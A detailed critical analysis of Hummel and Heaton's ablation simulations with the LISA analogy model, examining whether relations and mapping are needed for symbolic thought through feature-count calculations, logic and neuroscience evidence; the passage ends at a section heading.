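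In the surface task, the predicates point to the right answer, as step 2 above shows, but in the other three tasks some of them point to a wrong one. The Memory situation in the stacking task also contains a fork, which is small but has the opposite of the affordance. "Small", as applied to the toy, shares three features with the mouse's role and four with the fork's predicate, so a model that uses features alone will wrongly match the toy to the fork. To answer correctly, a model has to match the toy and the box as a pair to the mouse and the breadbox.

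Hummel and Heaton write in their abstract that no task could be performed using diagnostic features. This is true of the objects' features, but it is too strong for the surface task, where the predicates' features determine the affordance. That task tests whether a model can attach the affordance to an object it has not encountered before.

The features also have to be the same in every model. Otherwise, a model with relations might succeed because "smaller-than" happened to have more helpful features than "small", and we couldn't attribute its success to structure. The published feature lists depart slightly from this rule. In the Cat version of the stacking task, the predicates for the mouse and the fork in Memory each have one more feature than in the versions with relations. Nothing in Perception shares this feature, and both candidates have it, so it probably makes little difference.

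Memory never contains more than one earlier situation, because Hummel and Heaton wanted to know what each model could do with new objects after a single example. A network with a suitable design can learn almost any task by training on it directly, and this would obscure the difference between the models.

Copying statements by analogy is turned off in all four models to keep the comparison fair, so the answer to every task is a feature that fires in step with an object. Any model that can bind can produce such an answer, but none of the four can produce a new statement, such as a plan for making coffee. Hummel and Heaton think they lose little by leaving copying out. To copy, they argue, a system that can already map needs only a way to detect that its mappings have ruled out every existing counterpart for some element. They see relations and mapping as the harder steps.

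### Why the outcome was not obvious

A model without relations won't necessarily fail a task that requires them. In 1997, LISA matched tall(Abe) and short(Bill) to taller-than(Chris, Dean). Earlier models of analogy could not have done so, because they matched a predicate only to another with the same number of arguments (the n-ary restriction). LISA needed very little overlap in features, since "tall" shared one of its four features with the first role of "taller than", and "short" shared one of four with the second.

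Hummel and Holyoak also tried a case with more roles. In one situation, Abe is taller than Bill and Bill is taller than Charles. The other had a single statement with three roles, for the top, middle and bottom of an ordered list. LISA matched Abe to the top, Bill to the middle and Charles to the bottom, with both statements about height in working memory together.

With that flexibility, the mapping-only model might solve the stacking task.

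The 1997 test was easier than the stacking task. The few shared features all pointed to the correct match, and the other situation contained no candidates besides Chris and Dean. The test showed that LISA can match one-place predicates to a relation when the features favor the match, but not what happens when they favor something else, as they do with the fork. The closest equivalent to the 1997 test would be a mapping-only model with smaller-than(mouse, breadbox) in Memory, so it matters which kind of Memory the mapping-only model had.

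Other evidence suggested that mapping could do a lot without relations. In 2003, Hummel and Holyoak showed that LISA, without any multi-place predicates, could learn the identity function, f(x) = x, which returns its input. But that version of LISA could also copy statements, so the result does not show how much mapping contributed by itself.

Relations might also have made up for missing mapping, because a relation's proposition unit keeps the matches for its two objects consistent while the unit is active. The stick task tests a case where this seems least likely to work, because the stick's shape and color are separate one-place facts with no relation connecting them. When the model considers the color, it has to remember what it matched the stick to by shape.

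Hummel's view of the two intermediate models seems to have changed. In *Beyond the binding problem*, a seminar talk about simulations of this kind, Hummel (2021) speculated that neither ability gives an animal any advantage over simple binding without the other. In the later article, he and Heaton describe each as useful by itself, since each lets a model solve a task that the binding-only model fails. This weakens their explanation of why symbolic thought took so long to evolve. If each ability is useful alone, natural selection could have favored one long before the other appeared.

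## What binding alone can do

In the surface task, a cat that has once walked on a shelf sees an unfamiliar table with a bowl on it. All four versions of LISA inferred that the cat can walk on the table. Binding is enough for this, and for many abilities that seem to need relations.

### From one shelf to any surface

In this task, each predicate is a list of numbered visual features, and the inference depends on how many features two lists share. The table's predicate has features 1 to 6, and the bowl's has 7 to 12. In Memory, the shelf's predicate has 1, 2, 3, 4 and 7, plus "can be walked on". The vase's has 1, 7, 8 and 9, plus "cannot be walked on".

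| | Shared with the shelf's predicate | Shared with the vase's predicate |
|---|---|---|
| Table's predicate | 4 (features 1, 2, 3, 4) | 1 (feature 1) |
| Bowl's predicate | 1 (feature 7) | 3 (features 7, 8, 9) |

When the table and its predicate fire, the shelf's predicate wins by four features to one, so "can be walked on" fires with the table. When the bowl and its predicate fire, the vase's predicate wins by three features to one, so "cannot be walked on" fires with the bowl.

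If the table and the bowl fired together instead, all twelve features would be active, and the shelf's predicate would beat the vase's by five to four. "Can be walked on" would then fire with both objects, so its firing would not show which one the cat can walk on. This is a calculation from the feature lists, because Hummel and Heaton did not run a version without binding.

The features also have everyday labels, such as "shiny" and "level", but these do not reproduce the counts. With the labels, the bowl's predicate shares as many features with the shelf's as with the vase's, even counting a "cannot walk" label that gives away the answer. Anyone rebuilding the task should use the numbered features.

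All four models solved the task in about the same number of time steps. Hummel and Heaton list this among their unexpected findings and conclude that adding relations or mapping need not interfere with simpler abilities. But the task contains no relations, so nothing had to be rewritten for the models that lack them. The binding-only and relations-only models therefore ran the same simulation, apart from random noise, and so did the two models with mapping. The comparison shows only that learning mapping connections did no harm, which is unsurprising because the first match was already correct and the connections could only reinforce it.

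The inference didn't depend on anything specific to the table, so it would work equally well for a piano lid or a car roof with the same visual features. Hummel and Heaton call this universal inductive generalization. A system with units only for whole combinations, such as "brown, level and in the kitchen", can handle only cases that lie between its training examples (within their "convex hull", in machine learning terms). A separate unit for "can be walked on" can attach to any object, so the system can handle cases well beyond those examples. Hummel and Heaton point out that even young kittens cope with new rooms, which suggests that this ability doesn't require much experience.

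The object can be new only if its visual properties are familiar. Hummel and Heaton call such properties invariants, because the same neurons respond to them whatever else is in view, and they argue that any intelligent animal must be able to detect them. The simulation shows what binding can do with hand-coded invariants, but not how a brain comes to detect them.

A single example also can't show which properties matter. Paper stretched over a frame can be as large, flat and level as a table, so the model would wrongly infer that a cat can walk on it. Hummel and Heaton acknowledge that overgeneralization is the main danger of this kind of representation, and compare it to a small child calling every four-legged animal a "doggie".

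### Relations with one end fixed

One-place predicates such as can-walk-on(shelf) and hand-distance(glass) work because the missing argument, the cat in the first and the hand in the second, never changes. Reaching for a glass also involves its direction from the hand and its shape relative to the hand. Hummel and Heaton rewrite these in the same way, as hand-angle(glass) and hand-shape(glass).

Each of these needs one role binding instead of two. If working memory holds four to six bindings, a person could track how far four to six objects are from the hand, rather than two or three. So the shortcut may be worth using even for a brain that can represent relations.

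Russell (1903) described the logic behind the shortcut in *The Principles of Mathematics*. He noted that a fixed relation to a fixed thing can be said of a single subject, as in "more than a yard long". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Relations* (2016) calls this a relational property. For example, being married to Cleopatra is a property of Antony, even though marriage is a relation between two people.

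A one-place predicate can also compare objects with something fixed other than the animal's own body. A cat could have one for "fits through the cat flap". But each fixed thing needs its own predicate. To judge whether objects fit inside each of 1,000 containers, an animal would need 1,000 predicates, and none of them would help with a new container. Body parts are few and always present, so they suit this method well.

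Hummel and Heaton suggest that the posterior parietal cortex, which helps guide movement, codes space this way. Some evidence supports self-centered coding in this region. According to *Cognition in Sensorimotor Control*, one parietal area, 5d, represents a target's location mainly relative to the hand. *Neural Encoding of Direction and Distance across Reference Frames* reports brain scans of people preparing to reach for a target. Early in planning, most of the upper parietal and premotor areas encoded the target's distance relative to one or more reference points, such as the gaze or the hand.

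The closest known match to a one-place predicate for "how far and in what direction from me" is the object-vector cell, found in the medial entorhinal cortex, next to the hippocampus. These cells fire when an animal is at a particular distance and direction from an object. *Visual stimulus features that elicit activity in object-vector cells* reports that they do so whatever the object's shape, color or familiarity, though they respond more readily to taller objects. *Microcircuits for spatial coding in the medial entorhinal cortex* reports that they make up about 15% of the cells recorded in the region's upper layers. If there are two objects in the room, a cell's firing doesn't show which one it is responding to, so the brain still has to bind the distance and direction to an object.

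The parietal cortex also codes space that isn't self-centered. *What Does Dorsal Cortex Contribute to Perception?* reviews evidence that the visual pathway leading there processes spatial properties even when the person doesn't have to act. *Causal evidence for dorsal stream involvement in object shape recognition* cites growing evidence that part of the right parietal cortex responds selectively to how an object's parts are arranged around its center. In *Timing of Allocentric and Egocentric Spatial Processing in Human Intracranial EEG*, eight recording sites in the parietal cortex of four patients were more active when the patients judged positions relative to other objects than relative to themselves.

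Hummel and Heaton say only that the region's apparent relations "may" be one-place predicates, and even this seems too simple as a description of the whole region. But the patients' recordings don't show that the brain uses two-place predicates either. The patients judged which ball was closer to a yellow mark, and if the mark is always the reference point, "close to the mark" needs only one argument. To rule this out, an experiment would have to vary both objects and test pairs the person has never seen together.

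### Kinds of things, and order

Binding alone can form at most 2ⁿ groups from n elements, because each element is either in a group or out of it. For example, "large", "red" and "heavy" can form eight groups, including the empty one.

Logicians arrive at the same number for statements that use only one-place predicates. *A Normal Form for Monadic Formulas* (1985) proves that n such predicates sort things into 2ⁿ kinds, and that any complete statement made from them is equivalent to one about which kinds exist. For example, "large" and "heavy" give four kinds of thing, and "everything large is heavy" means that no large things that aren't heavy exist. If at least one thing exists, these four kinds allow 15 worlds. Ten predicates give 1,024 kinds and about 1.8 × 10³⁰⁸ worlds, which is more than any animal needs, so the finite number of combinations is not much of a handicap in itself.

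Ordering is the main difficulty. Suppose we use ten yes-or-no predicates to describe 1,025 objects, all of different sizes. The predicates can distinguish only 1,024 kinds of object, so at least two objects must satisfy exactly the same predicates. Any formula built from these predicates that makes the first larger than the second also makes the second larger than the first.

The predicates can order up to 1,024 sizes if we give each size its own kind and list which kinds are larger than which. One-place predicates can therefore handle an ordering with a fixed number of grades, but not one that can always be extended.

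A theorem from 1915 leads to the same conclusion. The encyclopedia entry *Modern Logic* reports that Leopold Löwenheim proved that no one-place formula can hold in every finite world and fail in an infinite one. It follows that we can't use one-place predicates to describe a series that must go on forever. With larger-than, we can do so in three statements:

- Nothing is larger than itself.
- If x is larger than y and y is larger than z, then x is larger than z.
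- For everything, there is something larger.

Only an infinite world can satisfy all three.

Löwenheim also found a procedure that always determines whether a one-place formula is valid, meaning true in every possible world. A later result by Alonzo Church implies that no such procedure exists once a logic allows two-place predicates in general. Allowing predicates with three or more places makes no further difference, because Löwenheim had shown that the problem for all formulas reduces to the problem for two-place ones. The important break is therefore between one-place and two-place predicates, which is also where Hummel and Heaton draw it. Some two-place predicates are exceptions, though. Burgess (2012) notes in *Monadic and Dyadic Logic* that the procedure still exists if we add identity ("is the same thing as") to the one-place predicates.

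### Why splitting a relation loses information

Suppose we know that a mouse is larger than an ant and an elephant is larger than a dog. Models without relations split these facts into one-place predicates, giving a large mouse, a small ant, a large elephant and a small dog. If "x is larger than y" means only that x is large and y is small, it follows that the mouse is larger than the dog.

Martin's *Notes on Leibniz' Theory of Relations* contains a short proof of a related problem. If "a bears R to b" means only that a has one property and b has another, every relation becomes transitive. For example, suppose Alice loves Sam and Sam loves Betty. Then Alice is a lover and Betty is loved, so "Alice loves Betty" would be true, because the two properties don't record who loves whom.

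We might hope to avoid this by choosing better properties. Russell argued that for asymmetrical relations (those that can't hold in both directions, such as "greater than") no choice will work. Suppose L is greater than M:

1. Calling L "great" isn't enough, because M may be great too.
2. Calling L "greater than M" puts M inside the property, so the relation is still there.
3. Giving each its size, say five meters and three meters, helps only if five is greater than three. That is another asymmetrical relation, and explaining it through properties of the sizes starts the problem again.
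4. Saying only that the sizes differ doesn't indicate which is greater, because difference runs both ways.

He also rejected the idea that the relation is a property of the pair as a whole, because the pair L and M is the same whichever is greater. He concluded that some asymmetrical relations must be basic. Relations such as "the same color as" are easier to reduce, because two things can be related in this way by sharing a property.

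Some philosophers disagree. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports recent arguments that the world contains only symmetric relations. Others classify relations such as sameness of shape as internal, meaning that the natures of the two things determine whether the relation holds. We could say the same of "larger than", since two objects' sizes determine which is larger. But this doesn't answer Russell's third step, because the sizes themselves still have to be ordered.

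*The Myth of Relations* defends a world without relations in another way. It starts from the inference that if all doves are birds, then all wings of doves are wings of birds. One-place logic can't prove this because it treats "wing of a dove" and "wing of a bird" as two separate predicates. The chapter argues that adding a scheme for eliminating relational predicates repairs the logic, so this failure doesn't prove that relations exist.

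Russell's argument concerns what facts consist of, and a brain doesn't have to represent every fact it uses. It could store each object's size as a level on an internal scale and use a separate mechanism to pick the higher level. It would then correctly choose the larger of two new objects without a predicate for "larger than". But it would lack a representation of the relation that it could use in further reasoning, for example to represent that Mary knows that the lion is larger than the monkey.

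### Nesting without relations

Hummel and Heaton say that multi-place predicates make unlimited nesting, or recursion, possible. They acknowledge that one-place predicates can also be nested, as in large(red(sittable(surface))), but argue that this is equivalent to one flat predicate, large-red-sittable(surface), which is already among the 2ⁿ groups.

The reply works for properties like these because their order doesn't matter and repeating one adds nothing, but it doesn't work for every one-place expression. "The day before" takes one argument, yet the day before the day before Friday is Wednesday, not Thursday. Similarly, applying "successor of" repeatedly, starting from zero, gives 1, 2, 3 and so on forever, whereas flat grouping of zero and "successor of" would give only four combinations.

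Hummel and Heaton say that without recursion nobody could express "I think x", "I disagree with x" or "It used to be the case that x". The last takes one argument. The other two have a second, the thinker, but it is always "I", so we can drop it by the same reasoning that turned distance(glass, hand) into hand-distance(glass). All three need nesting, but none needs a predicate with two free arguments.

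The relation between a number and the next one defines the function "successor of", since, as Russell observed, a relation defines a function whenever each thing has only one partner. But a system can apply the function repeatedly without having a predicate for that relation. Logicians also study systems that have functions but no relational predicates separately. *Finite Herbrand Models for Monadic Clauses with Unary Function Symbols* (2016) concerns a logic with only one-place predicates, one-place functions and a single variable. Its functions can be nested to any depth, yet a procedure can still decide its formulas.

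Hummel and Heaton are right that binding alone can't nest one statement inside another. If the neurons for "false", "used to be", "large" and "lion" all fire together, nothing shows which applies to which. To bind "false" or "used to be" to a whole statement, a brain needs something that stands for that statement.

LISA uses its proposition units to nest statements, and the versions without relations keep these units. Those versions might therefore be able to nest statements too, but none of the four tasks tests this.

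Relations don't guarantee unlimited expression either. Ten two-place relations and ten objects give 10 × 10 × 10 = 1,000 basic statements, and the number grows without limit only if statements can contain other statements. One human language may have relations without this nesting. Hummel and Heaton say that all languages express relations with several arguments, and that all have recursion except possibly the Amazonian language Pirahã, for which they cite Daniel Everett's 1986 account.

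## What fails without relations or without mapping

All four models solved the surface task because the predicates' features led directly to the right answer. In the other three tasks, the features led to a wrong answer, which a model could avoid only by using relations, mapping or both.

As in the surface task, Hummel and Heaton's everyday labels for the features don't always agree with the numbered features. For example, the box in the stacking task resembles the right and wrong remembered objects equally by the labels, but resembles the wrong one more by the numbers. The counts below use the numbers from the accepted draft of August 2025. The abstract of the 2026 published version reports the same 17 simulations and draws the same conclusion.

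### Stacking a toy on a box

An animal sees a toy and a box and has to work out whether the toy can go on top of the box. It remembers a mouse that was smaller than a breadbox and could go on top of it. It also remembers a large table and a small fork, and the fork's predicate carries the opposite feature, "cannot go on". (Forks do go on tables, of course. Hummel and Heaton needed a misleading object, so it is best to ignore what one knows about cutlery.)

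| In Perception | Right match in Memory | Wrong match in Memory |
|---|---|---|
| Toy, as the small thing | Mouse, 3 shared features | Fork, 4 shared features |
| Box, as the large thing | Breadbox, 3 shared features | Table, 4 shared features |

LISA adjusts these counts for the size of each predicate. In the equations of Hummel and Holyoak (1997), a predicate's support is its number of active features divided by one more than its total number of features. In the versions with relations, the mouse's role has four features and the fork's predicate has five, so the mouse gets 3/5 = 0.60 and the fork gets 4/6 = 0.67. The breadbox gets 3/6 = 0.50 and the table gets 4/7 = 0.57. Considered separately, both objects in Perception still match the wrong thing.

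A relation changes this because the mouse and the breadbox share a proposition unit. That unit receives support in proportion to the highest activation each of its role bindings has reached since the current statement in Perception began, so the mouse's partial match still contributes while the box is firing. With the numbers above as a rough stand-in for activation, smaller-than(mouse, breadbox) gets 0.60 + 0.50 = 1.10, while the separate statements about the fork and the table get only 0.67 and 0.57. The unit for the mouse and the breadbox wins and passes activation down to both of its role bindings. On one of the toy's next turns, this extra activation lets the mouse beat the fork, and "can go on" fires with the toy.

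Both models with relations solved the task this way. In Hummel and Heaton's plots, the toy's feature at first tends to fire with "cannot go on", until the relation overcomes this tendency.

The mechanism picks the mouse only because Memory contains no relation between the fork and the table. If Memory contained one, that relation's proposition unit would receive 0.67 + 0.57 = 1.24, and the mechanism would pick the fork.

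The binding-only model failed in both of its versions. In the Cat version, Memory contains no relations, so nothing indicates which small thing goes with which large thing. The model therefore has no basis for choosing the mouse, and it chooses the fork because of its features.

The Balint's version has smaller-than(mouse, breadbox) in Memory, but it perceives the toy and the box in two separate statements. While the toy fires, only the mouse's half of the relation gets support, and it loses to a competitor, 0.60 to 0.67. By the time the box fires and supports the breadbox, the activations in Memory have returned to zero. Hummel and Heaton conclude that knowing a relation does not make up for being unable to perceive it.

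They did not simulate the reverse case, in which a model perceives relations but has none in Memory. They compare such a model to children who are only beginning to discover relational concepts. The feature counts suggest that it would fail too, because no unit in Memory would combine the support for the mouse with the support for the breadbox.

The mapping-only model failed even though every statement fired twice. On the first pass, the toy activates the fork and the box activates the table. LISA's learning rule stores both matches, so the model makes the same mistake more strongly on the second pass. The one-to-one constraint can't rule out these matches either, because they are one-to-one.

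It also makes little difference whether the mapping-only model has the Cat's Memory or the Balint's. With either one, the toy fires alone and matches the fork first.

### What the model predicts about Balint's syndrome

Because the Balint's version fails, Hummel and Heaton predict that patients with Balint's syndrome will be unable to decide whether one unfamiliar object can go on top of another.

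Patients with Bálint's syndrome have difficulty seeing more than one object at a time, which doctors call simultanagnosia. They also reach inaccurately for things they see and have trouble directing their eyes (Chechlacz and Humphreys, 2014, *The enigma of Bálint's syndrome*).

The first known case seems to fit the prediction. According to *Assessing higher-order visual functions*, the patient whom the Hungarian physician Rezsö Bálint described in 1909 was an engineer with normal visual acuity, strength and dexterity who could no longer assemble models. But the same account attributes this to his inability to shift his attention from place to place. Assembling a model also takes much more than judging which part fits on which, so the case is only weak support.

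A patient could also fail for a simpler reason than the model does. *Seeing without a Scene* describes a woman who, when a doctor showed her a comb and a pipe, one behind the other, reported seeing one or the other but never both. Someone who can't see the toy and the box together may be unable to compare them even if she still understands relations. The model, by contrast, represents both objects and their sizes and lacks only the unit that joins them.

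Binding may also fail in patients, although every version of the model can bind. The same article reports on a patient who could read a word but couldn't correctly name the color of its ink. The woman who saw only the comb or the pipe said that an opaque yellow plastic pitcher looked like a pitcher of lemonade. She had the shape and the color right but combined them wrongly. According to *Hierarchical processing in Balint’s syndrome*, patients also have difficulty combining the parts of a single object, and some cannot see a large shape made up of smaller ones at all.

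In a fairer test, the experimenter would present the objects one at a time, check that the patient can describe the size of each, and then ask whether one could go on the other. A patient who described both sizes correctly but still could not answer would resemble the model. He should do better if the experimenter told him that the toy is smaller than the box, because this would supply the missing relation. A patient who passed without this help might be comparing two remembered sizes, which the model has no mechanism for doing.

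### A stick for termites

In the stick task, a chimpanzee sees a new stick and a spare stick and has to work out whether the new one can get termites out of a mound. The chimpanzee remembers a termite stick, which worked, and a useless stick, which did not. The new stick has the shape of the termite stick but the color of the useless one.

| What fires in Perception | Closest match in Memory | Shared features | What the match carries |
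|---|---|---|---|
| New stick's shape | Termite stick's shape | 4 | Nothing about termites |
| New stick's color | Useless stick's color | 4 | "Cannot get termites" |
| Spare stick's color | Termite stick's color | 4 | "Can get termites" |

No other pair of predicates shares any features. A model without mapping therefore gets the new stick wrong, because the stick's color activates "cannot get termites". By the same counts, "can get termites" should fire with the spare stick.

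Hummel and Heaton assigned "can get termites" to the termite stick's color, even though its length and thinness are what matter. They did this so that a model would have to match the sticks by shape and then use that match when dealing with the color. If the feature belonged to the shape, binding alone would solve the task, as it did for the shelf and the table.

The learning rule of Hummel and Holyoak, with the learning rate of 0.9, shows how mapping can do this:

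1. The new stick's shape fires and activates the termite stick's shape. The two sticks are active together, so LISA learns a positive connection from the new stick to the termite stick, which can be as strong as 0.9. Because of the one-to-one constraint, the spare stick's connection to the termite stick falls to as low as −0.9.
2. The new stick's color fires. Features favor the useless stick by four to zero, but the learned connection favors the termite stick.
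3. The termite stick appears in two statements in Memory, one about its shape and one about its color. Its shape already corresponds to the new stick's shape, so the connection from the new stick's color to it is negative, about −0.45. The termite stick's color is the only one left.
4. The termite stick's color carries "can get termites", which now fires in step with the new stick.

The two models with mapping solved the task, while the binding-only and relations-only models failed. In the plots, the successful models also fail to connect the new stick with termites before about step 270. The learned connections take effect between about steps 270 and 380.

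This timing fits each statement firing once, as in Hummel and Heaton's description of the method, or twice, as their discussion implies. In the 1997 algorithm, a one-place statement runs for 300 steps, so steps 270 to 380 would cover the end of the first statement and the start of the second. This matches the sequence above and needs only one pass. But if each of the three statements ran for about 90 steps, a second pass would begin around step 270.

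Whichever account is right, the 1997 rule implies that LISA has to update its connections before the pass is over. If it waited until all three statements had fired, the termite stick would have been active with the new stick, through shape, and equally active with the spare stick, through color. The one-to-one step would cancel both connections. The useless stick would have been active only with the new stick, so that connection would be strong, and the model would choose the wrong answer. Checking the code that Hummel and Heaton posted can settle both the number of passes and the timing of the updates.

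The order of the statements matters for the same reason. Across all features, matching the new stick to the useless stick and the spare stick to the termite stick gives eight shared features, while the intended matching gives only four. The simulation still reaches the intended matching because the statements about shape fire first. It makes sense for an animal choosing a tool to attend to shape before color, but this order is built into the simulation, which doesn't explain how the animal would know to use it.

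The draft's text also contradicts its table about which features mislead the models. One sentence attaches "can get termites" to what the table lists as the useless stick's color. Another attributes the failures to the spare stick's similarity in color to the useless stick, although the two share no color features. In the table, the misleading similarity is between the new stick and the useless stick. The table is more likely to be right, since it fits the rest of the explanation and the results.

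### An unfamiliar coffee maker

The coffee-maker task uses the Braun KF20, whose water tank sits above its filter basket. The familiar machine in Memory has its tank beside the basket. The model has to infer that water goes into the KF20's tank.

Perception contains three facts about the KF20: its tank is above the basket and connected to it, its tank is open, and its basket is conical. Memory contains the corresponding relation between tank and basket, the fact that water goes into the tank, and one fact each about the machine's base, carafe and switch. The switch's predicate includes the feature "water cannot go in here".

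| What fires in Perception | Intended match in Memory | Misleading match in Memory |
|---|---|---|
| Tank, as the part above | Tank, as one of two parts side by side (3 features) | Base (4 features) |
| Basket, as the part below | Basket, as the other part (3 features) | Carafe (4 features) |
| Tank is open | Water goes into the tank (2 features) | Switch (3 features) |
| Basket is conical | None | Water goes into the tank (3 features) |

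The model therefore first has to match the KF20's tank to the familiar tank, even though the features favor the base. It then has to use that match when "the tank is open" fires, even though the features favor the switch.

Only the model with both relations and mapping succeeded. The feature lists show where each of the others goes wrong:

- The binding-only model fails at the first step. It matches the tank to the base and the basket to the carafe, and when "the tank is open" fires, it responds with the switch.
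- The mapping-only model makes the same mistake at the first step and then remembers it. When "the tank is open" fires, the learned connection favors the base and the features favor the switch. Nothing favors the familiar tank.
- The relations-only model gets the first step right. Every predicate involved has six features, so the proposition unit joining the familiar tank and basket collects 3/7 + 3/7 = 0.86, against 4/7 = 0.57 for the base or the carafe. But the model doesn't store the match. When "the tank is open" fires, it has to choose again from features alone, and the switch wins.

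"The basket is conical" shares three features with the fact that water goes into the tank and two with the switch's predicate. This suggests that in the relations-only and binding-only models, "water can go in here" would instead fire with the filter basket, because no learned match prevents it.

The model with both abilities uses the relation to match the tanks correctly and learns a connection between them. That connection then has to overcome a disadvantage of only one feature, compared with four in the stick task. The coffee maker task is the hardest of the four because mapping cannot store a correct connection until a relation has found the match.

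Here Hummel and Heaton report that each statement fired once, and the full model still succeeded. The model must have learned the match during the first statement and used it before the pass ended, so a single pass could have been enough for the stick task too.

Their explanation of the second step also differs from their tables. They write that the three models lacking one or both abilities would tend to match the open tank to the open carafe, because the two "open" predicates have similar features. In the tables, however, these predicates share no features, and the misleading match is the switch. The list for the basket's role in Memory also includes a feature that belongs to the tank's role, probably by misprint. Taken literally, the list gives the basket two features in common with its counterpart instead of three. The relation would then receive 0.71, which is still more than 0.57, so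 neither slip changes the expected result.

### Why neither ability replaces the other

| Task | Binding-only | Relations-only | Mapping-only | Relations-and-mapping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surface | Solved | Solved | Solved | Solved |
| Stacking | Failed (both versions) | Solved | Failed | Solved |
| Stick | Failed | Failed | Solved | Solved |
| Coffee maker | Failed | Failed | Failed | Solved |

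The relations-only and mapping-only models each solved a task that the other failed. Hummel and Heaton conclude that the two are independent abilities and that basic symbolic thought needs both.

A relation combines evidence about two objects while a single statement is active, and the benefit ends with that statement. Mapping carries a match from one statement to the next but cannot check whether the match was right. Relations can therefore correct a misleading initial match, while mapping can only preserve whatever match the model has made.

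Some of these failures are more informative than others. The relations-only model's failure on the stick task shows little about what relations can do, because the task contains no relations. The model received the same statements as the binding-only model, so it could not do better. The coffee maker is a stronger test, because the relations-only model has a relation, uses it to find the right match, and fails only because it can't keep the match. The stacking task is the best evidence that mapping can't replace relations, since the mapping-only model had its mapping switched on and a second chance to use it.

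An example from Hummel and Holyoak suggests that mapping is still necessary even with richer relations, such as a relation that links whole statements to each other. In one situation, Sam knows that John loves Mary. In the other, Robert likes Beth, and Joe knows that Bill likes Susan. "John loves Mary" fits "Bill likes Susan" and "Robert likes Beth" equally well, so it doesn't determine on its own whether John corresponds to Bill or to Robert. John corresponds to Bill because Sam knows the statement about John and Joe knows the one about Bill.

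LISA processes the outer statement first. "Sam knows something" activates "Joe knows something", and LISA learns a connection between the two things known. When "John loves Mary" then fires, this connection favors "Bill likes Susan". The outer relation is essential, but it also gives LISA another match to remember, because without mapping the relation's effect would be gone by the time the inner statement fired.

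Whether a task needs mapping depends on how the reasoner has stored the relevant facts, as well as on the task itself. The coffee-maker task needs mapping because Memory stores the arrangement of the parts in one statement and the fact about the water in another. If "water can go in here" were a feature of the familiar tank's role in the relation, the relations-only model could solve the task the same way it solved the stacking task.

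## Checking what the removals prove

An ablation removes one component of a system to see which abilities disappear. When a model fails after an ablation, we learn that this model needed that component for that task. Hummel and Heaton draw a much broader conclusion, that relations and mapping are minimal requirements for symbolic thought. People who study damaged brains often make the same jump from one damaged system to minds in general. There are ways to check how much of such a conclusion the evidence supports.

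### What the design settled in advance

Some of the 17 results could hardly have come out differently. Hummel and Heaton designed every task except the surface task to need an ability that some of the models lack. When one of those models fails, we learn mainly that the task was built correctly. Hummel and Heaton partly concede this, writing that it "may seem obvious" that only a model with relations can pass a task that depends on them, and describing the coffee-maker results as "exactly as expected".

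The number 17 also overstates the amount of testing. The surface and stick tasks contain no relations, so the four models amount to only two different ones on each task. Only 13 simulations differ by more than noise: two for the surface task, two for the stick task, five for stacking and four for the coffee maker.

The two most important of these are the mapping-only model's failure on the stacking task and the relations-only model's failure on the coffee maker, because in each case the ability the model had might have made up for the one it lacked.

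Feature counts alone predict even these results. The simulations are still useful, because LISA's units compete, take turns and receive random noise, so the results could have differed from what the counts predict. But they are only as general as the counts, and a single feature of the fork determines whether the stacking task "needs relations". If the fork's predicate shared three features with the toy's instead of four, the fork's support under the 1997 formula would drop from 0.67 to 0.50, the mouse's would stay at 0.60, and even the binding-only model would match the toy to the mouse.

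### Which ingredient does the work

An ablation may remove something simpler than the ability the modelers have in mind. Hummel and Heaton credit the success on the stacking task to the hierarchical structure of the relation. But their change removes the shared proposition unit, and the feature counts suggest that this unit wins simply by pooling the partial matches of the mouse and the breadbox. This is an interpretation of the tables that Hummel and Heaton do not state.

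If it is right, the unit doesn't have to stand for "smaller than". An animal could store small(mouse) and large(breadbox) as separate facts, plus a bare link recording that it met the two together. The link would collect the same evidence and pass support back to both objects in the same way. The animal could then solve the stacking task by remembering pairs, without comparing sizes.

To tell these two possibilities apart, a task would need pairs in which the smaller object is also large, such as a wardrobe and a truck. An animal with only "small", "large" and a link would treat both as large things and find nothing to match with the mouse. An animal that represents smaller-than(wardrobe, truck) could still make the match. But adding such a pair to the simulations would not show which possibility is right, because the modeler would write smaller-than(wardrobe, truck) into Perception by hand.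 In all 17 simulations, someone has compared the objects before the model starts.

The Balint's version raises a similar problem. Hummel and Heaton blame its failure on its inability to perceive relations, but the 1997 algorithm also clears the activity in Memory between statements. If Memory kept each binding's best match a little longer, the remembered relation would collect the same 1.10 that wins in the models with relations, and could then favor the mouse the next time the toy fired. The model may therefore fail because its Memory is cleared too soon, and Hummel and Heaton did not run a version that would rule this out.

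In the stick task, the model needs much less than the credited ability, structure mapping. It only has to store that the new stick goes with the termite stick, and that the spare stick therefore doesn't. A chimpanzee could do this by treating the new stick as a stand-in for the old one. Hummel and Heaton's own subtitle for this task, "Memory for Correspondences", describes the ingredient better than "structure mapping".

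### A rival without relations

If a task needs relations, any system without them should fail at it, whatever its design. Hummel and Heaton tried only one design without relations, which used the predicates "small" and "large". Another design could use a detector that responds to any object smaller than the one beside it. This is a one-place predicate, smaller-than-its-neighbor(x), because only x can vary. Such a detector is biologically plausible, since many neurons early in the visual system respond to how bright a spot is compared with its surroundings, and the detector would do something similar for size.

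Suppose the detector responds to the toy beside the box and responded to the mouse beside the breadbox, but never responded to the fork, because Memory records no comparison between the fork and the table. The toy and the mouse then share one or more extra features, depending on the detector's weight. The table of support values shows the support each candidate would get under the 1997 formula, using the features from the Balint's version.

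| Extra features from the detector | Support for the mouse | Support for the fork | Match for the toy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3/5 = 0.60 | 4/6 = 0.67 | Fork |
| 1 | 4/6 = 0.67 | 4/6 = 0.67 | Tie |
| 2 | 5/7 = 0.71 | 4/6 = 0.67 | Mouse |

With two extra features, the binding-only model should pass the stacking task. The coffee maker is harder because its misleading match leads by more. A detector for "attached to the filter basket" would have to contribute three features for the KF20's tank to match the familiar tank (0.60 against 0.57 for the base). The mapping-only model could then remember the match and use it.

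Hummel and Heaton could reply that this breaks their rule of giving every model the same features. But under that rule, their result shows only that a system needs more than binding when no feature of a single object indicates the answer. It doesn't show whether any real task meets that condition, and an animal's visual system doesn't have to follow the rule.

When the toy is between a marble and a box, it is smaller than one neighbor and larger than the other. The detector doesn't record which is which, so it can't show whether the toy should go on the marble or on the box. An animal could get around this by attending to two objects at a time and acting immediately. To rule that out, the experimenter could show the animal all the pairs first and test it on one of them later. A relation would still specify which object was smaller, whereas the detector would only have responded to the toy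 at some point.

### One run each, and no animals

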